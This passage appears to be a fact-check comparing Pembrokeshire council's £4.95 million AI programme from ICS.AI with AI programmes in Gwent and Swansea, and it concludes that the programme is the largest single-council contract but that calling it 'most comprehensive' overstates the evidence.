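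A council that is unsure where AI will help stands to lose the least by starting with office tools. Pembrokeshire's approach makes more sense if the assessment measured the work properly and the guarantee promises actual money, but the public cannot yet check either condition.

### Does the claim hold up?

Pembrokeshire's £4.95 million programme is the largest by cost among the programmes found. It costs well over the Gwent total, even with another two years of running costs added to that total, and one council is paying for all of it. It would still be the largest if the price included VAT.

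Pembrokeshire's programme is probably the most comprehensive in the range of services it plans to cover. The AI assessment looked at 25 service areas, and the first phase covers residents' enquiries, social care, education and council tax. Gwent's hub could eventually reach just as many departments, but the Abergavenny Chronicle noted that Torfaen's report did not detail how the council would use it. ICS.AI has not said how many of Pembrokeshire's 108 use cases the contract will deliver.

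Pembrokeshire's programme is not yet the most comprehensive in depth of use. Its AI agents could eventually do more of each task than an AI office assistant does, but no results from them have been published. Swansea already has about 3,500 staff using AI, and Gwent's plan for predicting children's needs could have more serious consequences than most of Pembrokeshire's first phase.

Pembrokeshire's programme is not the most comprehensive by number of councils or residents reached. The Gwent programme covers four councils with about 412,000 residents at the 2021 census, while Pembrokeshire's covers one council with about 125,000 residents.

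ICS.AI could fairly call this the largest known AI contract held by a single Welsh council. "Most comprehensive" goes further than the evidence.
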